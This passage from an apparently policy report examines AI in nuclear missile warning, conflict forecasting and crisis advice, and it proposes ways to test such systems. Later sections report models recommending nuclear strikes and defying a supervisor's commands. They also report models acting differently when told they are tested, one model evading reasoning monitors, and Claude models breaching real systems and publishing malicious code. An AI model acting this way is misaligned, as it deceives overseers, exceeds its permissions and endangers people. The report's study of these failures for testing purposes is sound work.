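Even a very accurate sensor can produce alarms that are nearly always false, because real attacks are so rare. A calculation shows why, though its figures are illustrative because nobody knows the true ones. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on this type of calculation, lists the lack of strong evidence for such probabilities as one of the method's main problems.

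Suppose that one in a million ambiguous events, such as a heat source that could be a missile, is an attack. Suppose also that a sensor and its classifier raise the alarm for 99% of attacks and for one in 10,000 harmless events. Out of 100 million events, they would raise the alarm for 99 of the 100 attacks and for about 10,000 harmless events. About 1% of alarms would therefore be for real attacks.

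The general rule is

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate).

With these figures, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,900. That is very strong evidence, but the odds started at about one to a million.

The table shows what happens when the assumptions change. Where there are two sensors, it counts only events that set off both.

| Assumption | Real alarms per 100 million events | False alarms per 100 million events | Chance that an alarm means attack |
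|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| One sensor with a tenth of the false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two fully independent sensors of the same quality | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors, where the second errs in 10% of the cases in which the first does | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
| One sensor, when one event in 1,000 is an attack | 99,000 | 10,000 | 91% |

Independent evidence can improve the reliability of warnings far more than a better classifier can. Cutting false alarms by 80%, the reduction in false tracks that the Space Force reported from its trial, would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 1% to only about 5%. A single sensor would need to cut its false alarms 10,000-fold to match the effect of adding a second, independent sensor. Better classifiers are still useful because fewer false alarms give crews more time to examine each alarm.

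Independence is also easy to lose. If the second sensor repeats just one in ten of the first one's errors, most of its value disappears.

Requiring two sensors to agree raises the share of attacks that the system misses, from 1% to 2% in the example. It also delays the warning. In Blair's timetable, radar cannot confirm a satellite's report until at least minute ten. The delay matters less to a country with submarines safely at sea.

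### Two sensors, one piece of software

The American armed forces call their version of this rule "dual phenomenology". Two sources that rely on different physical principles must confirm an attack before the United States retaliates. Richter and Tom name infrared satellites and radars as the main pair. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm from an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo.

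War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* gives a different pair, infrared satellites and sensors that detect nuclear explosions. It notes that an incoming rocket may carry a conventional warhead, so only the flash at the end of its track confirms that the attack is nuclear. A government that waited for the flash would have much better evidence, but it would have given up launch on warning.

Fusion can undo this protection. If one model turns satellite and radar data into a single score, a flaw in the model affects how both are interpreted, even if the sensors are physically independent. Richter and Tom warn that under time pressure operators may rely on a high-confidence fused assessment instead of checking that two separate systems agree. A War on the Rocks article describes a hypothetical sergeant at a warning base in Colorado who has always checked alarms against his sensor's settings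 and raw data. He then receives machine-learning tools to handle the growing flow of information. His check, like those at NORAD in 1979 and 1980, depends on seeing the separate readings.

A shared flaw is also hard to find in advance. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) notes that people must recognise or at least anticipate a source of systematic error before they can study it.

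Engineers can keep some of the benefits of fusion without losing independence. Richter and Tom suggest using a separate algorithm to assess each type of sensor, or making the fused result purely advisory. The Defense Innovation Unit requires its new tool to show its reasoning and where its data came from, which would help an analyst trace an alert back to particular sensors. Because results are due on screen within seconds, analysts would also need clear instructions to stop and check them.

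Richter and Tom judge that China probably has no firm dual-phenomenology rule. Chinese researchers emphasise speed, and some expect AI to distinguish real attacks from false alarms. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that their writers, unlike American military analysts, were mainly concerned with missed detections. Richter and Tom rely largely on published research, which cannot show what procedures Chinese officers follow, and they acknowledge that the question is hard to settle with much confidence.

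### Fear counted as evidence

The last row of the table shows what may happen in a crisis. If leaders think that one ambiguous event in 1,000 is an attack, a single alarm will seem about 91% likely to be real, although the sensor is no better than before. They could reasonably think an attack is more likely in a crisis, but they can't measure how much more likely. If the true rate is still one in a million, there is a 99% chance that the alarm is false.

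A crisis could also make the sensors less reliable. If the extra military activity made false alarms ten times as common, the 91% would fall to about 50%.

Blair wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that signs of an attack from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Under that formula, a tense political situation and one faulty sensor could have produced a confident report of an attack. Tension is a reason to start with a higher estimate of the chance of attack, but it cannot confirm that a particular heat source is a missile.

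### When 99.99% means 1%

A classifier's confidence scores are well calibrated if they match how often it is right. Of the events it scores as 90% likely to be attacks, about 90% should turn out to be attacks. Nobody can check this directly for nuclear attacks, and the way developers train a classifier can make its scores badly wrong.

Real attacks are so rare that developers have to add simulated ones to the training data. Suppose half of the training events are simulated attacks. A classifier with the error rates in the example would then learn to rate an alarm as 99.99% likely to be an attack, which would be correct for the training data. In service, about 1% of such alarms would be real attacks. Engineers can correct the score only by estimating how common real attacks are, and any estimate would be largely a guess.

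Designers also decide how readily a system raises the alarm. A more sensitive setting catches more attacks but also produces more false warnings. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which models an analyst deciding whether to alert a leader, treats this trade-off as the key to most warning problems. The best setting depends on what people will do with the warning. The Nautilus Institute studied a partly released US Strategic Command instruction and found that, for forces in a regional theatre, it allows for possible false warnings in return for more time. That makes sense if troops only need to take shelter, but not if a leader might respond with nuclear weapons.

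### Forecasting wars months ahead

Most conflict-forecasting systems learn from records of past violence. One of the best known is VIEWS, the Violence Early-Warning System, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo. It forecasts monthly deaths in conflicts that involve a state, up to 36 months ahead. It covers whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, also squares of land about 55 kilometres across. The modellers train it on data about past fighting, protests, geography, the economy and political institutions to find which combinations tended to come before violence.

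*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) gives accuracy figures for the 2020 version of VIEWS in Africa. Given one square and month with state conflict and one without, VIEWS would rank the violent one as riskier about 92% of the time. But only about 0.5% of the cases were violent, so a long list of risky places would still contain many false alarms.

Average precision, a stricter measure, reflects how many of the places that a model ranks as most dangerous actually see violence. A perfect model would score 1 and random guessing about 0.005. VIEWS scored 0.272, about twice the 0.13 for assuming that the current pattern of violence would continue, but most of its warnings would still have been wrong.

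The same paper presents HydraNet, a neural network that uses only the location and timing of past violence. It scored 0.304, slightly better than VIEWS, which uses political and economic data as well. HydraNet's score fell from about 0.6 at the start of the forecast period to below 0.25 by the end of the third year. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which tests another model against VIEWS, treats forecasting six months ahead as the best compromise. Three months may be too short for a useful warning, and twelve is probably further ahead than such models can reliably predict.

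Outbreaks of new wars are much harder to predict than the continuation of old ones. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that even very sophisticated models tend to miss the start of fighting in a peaceful place. In an earlier contest to predict changes in the number of deaths from fighting, most entries did worse than a forecast of no change. One reason is that 87% of country-months, and 99% of months in smaller map squares, have no such deaths, so a model can score well by predicting peace.

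Hegre and colleagues therefore asked contestants in the new challenge to give probabilities for a range of outcomes. A government worried about a sudden war needs those probabilities because an average forecast of 1.2 deaths could mean one or two deaths almost every month, or a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none.

### Language models as forecasters

Nemkova (*The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, 2026) asked two older language models whether conflict deaths in 22 countries would rise at least 30% above their recent level over the next 30 days. The models received only the country's name and the dates. For the countries with the most news coverage relative to their level of violence, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered no all 120 times, so it missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Meta's Llama 3.3 answered yes all 210 times for the countries with the least relative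 coverage. The models seemed to base their answers on each country's reputation.

A simple statistical formula did better than the models, using eleven facts about recent violence and no country names. The comparison was uneven, because the formula had current data and the models did not. When Nemkova gave the models three months of event counts, GPT-4o caught three of the five escalations it had missed, but both models' overall scores fell.

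The best AI forecasters now search the news before answering, and they have nearly caught up with human experts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 1.25 in the spring of 2026 and 20 in the second quarter of 2025. The latest lead was far too small to show that the professionals were better.

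Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Adding more bots did not help, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

In September 2026, AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and machines, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In some of the leading systems, models from different companies research parts of a question and debate the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from its own test, which compares AI with people who have outstanding forecasting records.

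Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It says AI has not matched its forecasters in client work, though it admits the sample is small. It also cites the large lead that Metaculus's professionals held over AI, but that lead had almost vanished by 2026. Its better objection is that contests use short-term questions, because organisers need answers soon enough to award the prizes.

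### Would the skill carry over to a nuclear crisis?

The Metaculus questions cover business, elections, science, sport and geopolitics. One from the spring was about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide. A forecaster who answers hundreds of such questions soon learns whether events they give a 20% chance happen one time in five, but nuclear crises are too rare to provide that feedback.

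Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a nuclear attack at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. That tenfold difference should matter a great deal to a government. But after 20 years without an attack, an observer who began by thinking the two figures equally plausible would be only about 55% confident that the lower one was more accurate. A forecaster who had predicted "no nuclear attack" every month since 1945 would have been right nearly every time without understanding anything about the risk.

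Habits that win forecasting contests could also be harmful in a nuclear crisis. Metaculus tells its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most questions, but it favours forecasters who miss sudden changes. The evidence would also be worse in a nuclear crisis, because much of the important information would be secret and each government would have reasons to bluff. Ten bots that read the same false news report would make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weak evidence, like agreement between two sensors that share a flaw.

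Some of this forecasting skill could still be useful in a nuclear crisis, which would probably include events that forecasters can practise on, such as troop movements, missile tests, border clashes and broken-off talks. A bot that predicted these well could help a government prepare for the next few days. It would be much less reliable at predicting whether a particular leader would use a nuclear weapon.

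### When a forecast causes what it predicts

A forecast of war can affect whether a war happens. A government whose software predicts an attack might move its missiles out of their bases as a precaution. Its rival could take this for preparation to attack, as in the Northland and Southland story, and the rival's reaction would seem to confirm the forecast. RYAN may have produced a slower version of this loop with human reporters.

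The harm from a mistaken forecast depends on who uses it. Hegre and colleagues describe international organisations that use forecasts to try to prevent violence or, more realistically, to limit its effects. A false alarm may lead these organisations to prepare unnecessarily, but a nuclear-armed government might respond to one by raising its alert level or attacking first.

Forecasts could also distort missile warning. If a forecast persuaded officers that one in 1,000 ambiguous events was an attack, instead of one in a million, their estimate of the chance that an alarm was real could rise from 1% to 91% without any new information from the sensors. If the forecast and the alarm came from the same merged data, an error in that data could affect the estimate twice. Warning crews could avoid this by reporting what the sensors show separately from any estimate of the rival's intentions.

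Accurate forecasts can also look wrong. If a warning leads a government to settle a dispute with its rival, the predicted war never happens. Anyone scoring the forecast would then struggle to tell this success from a false alarm.

### What a test programme would measure

Testers of a missile-warning system would start with its false-alarm rate. To be 95% confident that the system raises fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 harmless events, they would need to test it on about 30,000 such events without a false alarm. Recordings from real satellites and radars could supply that many.

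Testing for shared errors would take far more data. Testers would need to collect the first sensor's false alarms and see how often the second sensor repeats them. To show with the same confidence that it repeats fewer than 1%, they would need about 300 false alarms with no repeats. At the rate in the example, collecting that many would take about three million harmless events. A trial on 100,000 tracks, roughly the size of the Space Force's, would produce about ten false alarms, enough to reveal a serious overlap between the sensors' errors but not to rule out a smaller one.

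Testers can only use simulations to estimate how often the classifier would miss an attack. The simulations should vary widely and include large and small strikes, damaged sensors, and attacks designed by a separate team that knows how the classifier works. Testers should also compare the classifier's confidence scores with actual results on a realistic mix of harmless and dangerous events, because a test set that is half attacks would hide the error described above.

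A passing result would apply only to the version that testers had examined. The Defense Innovation Unit favours suppliers that can retrain and update their models automatically, but each update could change the error rates. Testers would need to rerun a fixed set of cases before each new version entered service, and to keep those cases out of the training data.

Forecasting systems should be tested on events that have not happened yet. If a language model is asked to "predict" an old crisis, its training data may already include the outcome, and *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research showing that telling a model to ignore such information does not reliably work. Testers should score forecasts of new outbreaks separately from forecasts about continuing wars, and compare every system with a forecast of no change.

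They should also measure what people do with the output. An exercise could randomly assign some staffs to receive the forecast and others to receive only the evidence behind it. If the staffs with the forecast raised their alert level sooner, a more accurate system might still make war more likely. Shanahan cautions that no simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that exercises are necessary but not sufficient. He wants staffs to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, so that leaders know which parts to question.

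## Can AI advisers be built and tested to favour restraint?

Warning systems report what is happening and forecasts estimate what may happen next, while advisers suggest what to do. Payne's games showed that a language model can produce fluent arguments for a nuclear strike when its instructions focus on winning. But users can change those instructions and developers can change the model, so a government could try to build an adviser that searches more thoroughly for ways to avoid a war. The government would then have to find out whether those changes would still work in a real crisis.

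### What an adviser could do

In the story of Northland and Southland, the Northland president approved a strike on missile trucks without knowing that some had left their base to hide. An AI adviser could have listed options that the staff had missed, such as telling Southland that the earlier strike on its radar was aimed only at air defences. It could have argued Southland's side and pointed out that a frightened government would also send its trucks out. It could have estimated how Southland would react to the strike. It could also have looked for ways to stop the fighting, such as a pause that neither leader would have to call a defeat.

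Specialists have proposed similar uses for AI. Panda and Reddie suggest that models could help players in human wargames think through an adversary's likely responses. CSIS's *AI and the Future of Conflict* describes research on AI that mediators could use to track proposals across drafts and generate more scenarios for negotiators to consider.

An unreliable model may still be useful for suggesting options and arguments, because a leader can judge those on their merits. Using it to estimate the enemy's reaction is riskier, because the leader usually cannot check the estimate.

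A model asked to argue an opponent's side may also misjudge that opponent. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude kept going further than it had announced, and attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne thinks Claude did this deliberately and that GPT-5.2 had assumed Claude reasoned the same way as GPT-5.2.

### A map or a forecast?

Leo Keay and Robert Peters both want planners to use AI to study escalation, but in different ways. Keay simulates an American war with China over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war with China and Russia in 2035. Nuclear use in these simulations usually stays limited and tends to begin before a state's survival is at stake. The most common result is a stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining after severe damage.

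Keay expects future staffs to use many specialised models together. One might map the steps of escalation, while others estimate military effects, assess the adversary's perceptions and identify possible ways to end the war. He thinks these tools should show leaders more of the paths a crisis could take, not predict what will happen.

Peters does want predictions. His model would contain profiles of individual Chinese leaders, information on China's aims and both sides' forces, and an estimate of how much each side has at stake. A commander ordered to respond to a Chinese nuclear attack could use it to compare possible strikes. Its output would be only a "single input" to the decision, and Peters would not let the model choose targets.

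Keay's method is safer, mainly because scholars could spend months arguing about the results, whereas Peters's commander would have to act on an answer in the middle of a nuclear war. But this difference could disappear in practice. If 50 of 500 simulations ended in nuclear use, a busy officer might take this as a 10% forecast.

More simulations would not make such a figure trustworthy. The margin of error falls from about 2.6 percentage points with 500 independent runs to about 0.3 with 50,000, but it shows only how precisely the researcher has measured the model. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares this to a butcher who weighs a steak 100 times with a thumb on the scale and gets a very precise wrong answer.

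The two proposals also come from overlapping circles. Keay has worked with the Heritage Foundation, where Peters works, according to RUSI's *Leo Keay*.

### Could the results make limited nuclear war look manageable?

Keay describes limited nuclear war as a narrow band of "optimal instability", in which there are reasons to escalate but also strong pressure to avoid catastrophe. A planner reading this could still think that a few nuclear strikes would probably stay limited.

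Proud Prophet, an American wargame played in 1983, gave its human players the opposite impression by ending in an all-out nuclear exchange. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, writes that the game shocked participants and contributed to a shift in American policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. Neither one game nor hundreds of simulations can prove how often escalation runs out of control.

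Even if most simulated nuclear wars stay limited, the most common result is a poor guide to the danger. Suppose that 95% of them stayed limited and killed 100,000 people each, while the other 5% became general wars and killed 100 million each. The average death toll would be about 5.1 million, and almost all of the expected deaths would come from the rare general wars.

A responsible adviser would therefore show the worst outcomes next to the most common one, with the death toll of each and the assumptions that explain the difference. It should give equal prominence to Keay's finding that nuclear use rarely brought a clear victory, which is a reason not to use nuclear weapons.

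### Changing the settings and the instructions

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether users without technical training could make a model less aggressive. They adapted the game by Rivera and colleagues in which one model runs eight nations for 14 days, using only the version with no initial incident. The model they used, Mistral-7B, is small and has little safety training. They ran the game ten times for each change.

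One change was to the "temperature" setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The others were short additions to the prompt. A context prompt summarised research on escalation in about 50 words. A planning prompt told the model to write privately about balancing its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions. A de-escalation prompt told it to write about ways to reduce the risk. The score adds up points for each action, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

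| Change | Average escalation score per nation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Context prompt | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Planning prompt | 4.61 | 28% |
| De-escalation prompt | 2.76 | 57% |

There were also no nuclear attacks with the de-escalation prompt. Without it, they averaged 0.08 per nation in each game, or about six across all ten games. If most of those few attacks came from one or two games, their absence with the prompt could be partly luck.

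Telling the model what to think about worked much better than telling it facts about escalation. A low temperature makes a model favour its most likely answer, which in this game was usually mild. It does not make a model cautious in general, because if the most likely answer were a nuclear launch, a low temperature would make launches more common.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their experiment is too narrow to support that conclusion. They tested one small model and, as they acknowledge, did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a nation that did nothing for 14 days would have scored better than most.

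Larger models may also disregard such instructions under pressure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an experiment on 12 newer models. Some launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands, and more advanced reasoning did not solve the problem.

### Reasoning in Japanese

In Touchent's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched far less often in Japanese than in English, which suggests another way to change a model's advice. To find out why, he varied the language of the prompt separately from the language he told the model to reason in. He used the version of the game in which the model's side was already winning.

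The model launched in 93% of runs when the prompt and its reasoning were both in English. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, it launched in 80%, a drop that could be due to chance. It launched in 37% with an English prompt and Japanese reasoning, and in 7% when both were in Japanese. The language of the reasoning therefore had a larger effect than the language of the prompt. A poor translation of the prompt cannot explain the fall from 93% to 37%, because both conditions used the same English text.

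The effect was weakest where a crisis adviser would need it most. When its side was losing and could win only by launching, Sonnet launched in 97% of English runs and 90% of Japanese ones. The effect was stronger in a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, which launched in 90% of English runs and 43% of Japanese ones. In one Japanese run, it wrote that a nation that chose genocide to win did not deserve victory.

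Switching from English to another language sometimes made a launch more likely. When its side was ahead, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of English runs and 13% of Japanese ones, but in every French and Portuguese run. Switching an American staff's adviser to Japanese would also be risky, because officers who could not read its reasoning would be less able to catch its mistakes. The experiment is more useful as a warning to testers than as a way to make advisers more restrained. A model that passes in English may fail in French, and allies who use the same product in their own languages may receive different advice.

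### Ask again and the answer may change

CSIS and the AI company Scale AI built the largest test of nuclear advice described so far in this report, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control, and acquiring nuclear weapons or stopping others from doing so. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

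In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. They recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Nuclear threats and use together made up 8% of answers from ERNIE and 23% from GLM, both Chinese models.

All five answers were the same for only 43% of escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An official who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be different. A lower temperature would probably make the answers agree more often, but it could hide the model's uncertainty without improving the advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model, recommended both no escalation and nuclear use more often than any other model.

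The models' choices also varied with the country they advised. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different doctrines, and the models often cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by four to eight percentage points.

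Restraint in one area also did not carry over to others. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it turned down arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven. The fixed answer options may have exaggerated these refusals. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed to cooperate on certain conditions.

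The benchmark has no correct answers or human answers for comparison, so it can show that a model is inconsistent, but not whether a nuclear recommendation rate of 8% or 23% is too high.

### Giving models something better to read

Panda and Reddie blame the models' aggression partly on the books and articles used to train them. They want strategists to write more about restraint, ways out of a crisis, ending a nuclear war after limited use, and accepting defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war. This work would be valuable even if no model were trained on it, because leaders could need the same advice.

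A few hundred new articles would be a tiny part of what a large model learns from, so their effect on models is uncertain. Developers could have more influence by training a finished model further on selected examples (fine-tuning), or by having it look up relevant documents before it answers. The weak result of Elbaum and Panter's context prompt is a reason for caution about the second method, although that prompt was only 50 words long and a collection of documents could provide much more information.

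League and Dawson suspect that the goals set in a game affect a model's behaviour more than its training texts do, because the models in their own games used nuclear weapons only when one side had orders to settle a dispute on its terms. They propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying who sets the goals and whether the players choose moves from a menu or write their own. This would be cheap, and a government should want the result before paying for new training texts.

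Anyone can publish text meant to influence AI models, including governments that want the models to favour them. League and Dawson cite research in *Nature* which found that where a government controls the press, models give answers friendlier to it when people ask in that country's language. It is not known whether such influence extends to military advice.

### A rival can exploit restraint

An adviser that always recommends backing down would score very well on Elbaum and Panter's scale but could be disastrous for the country that used it. GPT-5.2's losses in Payne's games without deadlines show the danger, because its opponents had learned that it would seldom escalate. In one game, Claude wrote that GPT-5.2's credibility was "shattered" and dismissed it as a bluffer. On the last turn, Claude announced a nuclear alert and then threatened GPT-5.2's cities.

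An earlier experiment by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros supported the same conclusion. It used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, so they did disastrously against hostile opponents.

GPT-5.2's restraint was a weakness, but it also consistently underestimated how far its opponents would go. A restrained player with better forecasts might have strengthened its position early and lost less. A real government, unlike a player in Payne's game, might prefer losing a province to fighting a nuclear war.

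Secrecy might not protect a government with a predictable adviser. League and Dawson point out that a state could better anticipate a rival's decisions if it knew which AI models the rival used. If the adviser were based on a commercial model, a rival could buy the same one and ask it thousands of times which threats would make it recommend a retreat.

### What should a test score?

Tests of AI advisers should count both escalation and victories, because an adviser can avoid escalation by recommending surrender or seek victory by recommending reckless action. Some test games should also continue after a concession, because scoring one crisis at a time is misleading. If a government considers nuclear war a million times worse than losing an island, then in a single crisis it should give up the island to avoid any chance of war greater than one in a million. But a rival who knows this can threaten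 again and take another island.

Testing advisers on pairs of nearly identical scenarios would also be useful. For example, the advice should change if the scenarios differ in whether radar has confirmed a missile launch, but not if they differ only in the order of the options. The table sets out one possible scorecard.

| What the adviser should do | How to test it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
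| Avoid needless force | Include a milder option that achieves the same aim | It recommends force anyway |
| Resist bullying | Play many rounds against an opponent that takes whatever it can | The opponent gains by making more threats |
| Respond to important evidence | Change one fact that matters | The advice stays the same |
| Ignore irrelevant details | Change the language, wording or order of options | The advice changes |
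| Know its limits | Ask questions with known answers and record its confidence | It is often wrong when it says it is sure |
| Find ways to stop | Have former negotiators judge its proposals | The other side could never accept them |

Testers should score the recommended action separately from the explanation. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) found that six models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, yet all six chose significantly harsher actions in the second round of a crisis than in the first.

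Before the test, political leaders would have to decide how much a government should concede to lower the risk of war, because a scorecard cannot determine this. Otherwise the developer would inadvertently set national policy by choosing the scorecard's weights. Testers should publish those weights where secrecy allows.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that behaves well because it is being tested may behave differently in real use. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country considering a full-scale war to change another government's policy. Each model rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. In half the runs, he added a sentence saying that the model was being tested for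 alignment with human values.

That sentence lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. Without it, the chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the most influence on 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. They did not clearly give more weight to civilians overall.

If officials put the same sentence in every real request, some models would give advice of little use. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell to 0.06, so it was refusing almost every war regardless of the facts. The models were also told about the test, so the experiment does not show what they do when they only suspect one.

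Newer models often show signs of recognising that they are being tested. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already warned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Apollo, an outside evaluator, went further, saying that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, Transformer reported. These were general safety tests, but a nuclear crisis exercise would be at least as easy for a model to identify as a test.

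The opposite mistake is to treat a real situation as a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in four runs that it was dealing with a real company's system. In two of them it then reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package on the open internet would be wrong, but persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was in 2026. It published the package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

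The people who ran the tests are partly to blame, because they had told the models something false. A crisis adviser would normally be told truthfully whether a crisis was real. But its training would have included far more fictional nuclear crises than real ones, so it might discount a statement that the crisis was real. An officer who had learned in exercises to get round a model's refusals by calling the decision a board game, as Touchent did, might also do so in a real crisis and get advice that assumes nobody will really die.

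### The parts of a credible test programme

Experts should face the same scenarios as the AI models, since a recommendation that looks reckless may be what most experts would give. Solopova and colleagues compared models with students at American universities, who had played four crisis simulations as part of their courses. The models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, but only between 16% and 33% in the second. The second range is about what random choices would have produced, since each question had three to six options. Students are not crisis staff, but the fall suggests that testing only the opening moves of a crisis could make models look better than they are.

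The more important comparison is between people with an AI adviser and people without one. Rautenbach proposes wargames that vary only whether players have an adviser and are simple enough to run dozens or even hundreds of times. If 10% of teams without AI used nuclear weapons and the adviser halved that rate, testers would need about 430 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller trials could measure more common events, such as teams contacting the enemy or noticing an error that testers had planted in the advice.

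Tests should use **varied scenarios and languages**. The scenarios should include false alarms, real attacks, winning and losing positions, and crises that continue for many rounds. Testers should also alter historical cases. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. A model that recommends a blockade in the Cuban missile crisis may likewise be repeating what Kennedy did. If testers change the facts so that a blockade would fail, they can see whether the model still recommends one.

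**Repeated runs.** A model that recommends a nuclear strike one time in five has an 80% chance of passing a single run and a 33% chance of passing five in a row. To rule out a rate of 1% in a given scenario with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300 runs without a strike recommendation. Repetition will not reveal an error that appears every time, so testers also need several models and some outside standard.

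**Hostile inputs.** Some testers should play the enemy. They could plant false intelligence, leave out important reports, or hide instructions to the model in a document that staff would ask it to summarise. CSIS suggests testing under conditions such as missing information and damaged communications, and looking for failures such as overconfidence, misreading an adversary and recommending force too early. Testers should also imitate a leader who keeps asking until the model gives the answer he wants.

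The developer wants to sell the adviser and the military office that ordered it wants it to work, so an outside evaluator should have the final say. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that Anthropic agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigate its four incidents. Outsiders can reach a different conclusion from the developer about the same behaviour. After a separate incident in British government testing, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagreed about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives improved training and awareness of the test as the possible explanations.

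Evaluators of a nuclear adviser would need security clearances, access to senior officials and a copy of the model that the supplier could not change during the test. League and Dawson write that few institutions have all of this, and suggest that universities, AI companies and government laboratories cooperate. They work at one such laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, which would be a natural candidate for funding to do this work. The fixed copy may be older than the model officials use, so evaluators would have to compare the two before applying the results.

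## Could AI help adversaries communicate and check each other's claims?

An AI adviser might propose a message that could end a crisis, but the other leader still has to receive it and believe it. Both were difficult in the Cuban missile crisis. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to bargain through slow diplomatic channels and improvise others. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962, which hinted that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, took about half a day to reach Washington in full. The next morning Moscow radio broadcast another letter, which also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers had to guess which letter reflected Soviet policy and whether Khrushchev was still in control.

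Modern equipment would have delivered both letters within minutes, but the advisers would still have had to work out why they contradicted each other.

### Hotlines, and who lacks them

The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 has always carried written messages, not phone calls. Most hotlines between leaders began as encrypted teleprinter lines, which governments later replaced with computers, according to the Crypto Museum. Writing gives translators time to work and leaves both sides with the same record. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate.

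Risk reduction centres handle more routine messages. The American and Russian centres, which grew out of a 1987 agreement, exchange short, formatted notices around the clock, mostly about arms control (Al-Sayed, 2026, *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*). Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each side promised at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. A warning officer who sees the launch then knows what it is, if someone has passed on the notice. In 1995 Norway told Russia about a research rocket, but the notice apparently never reached the Russian radar crews, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin.

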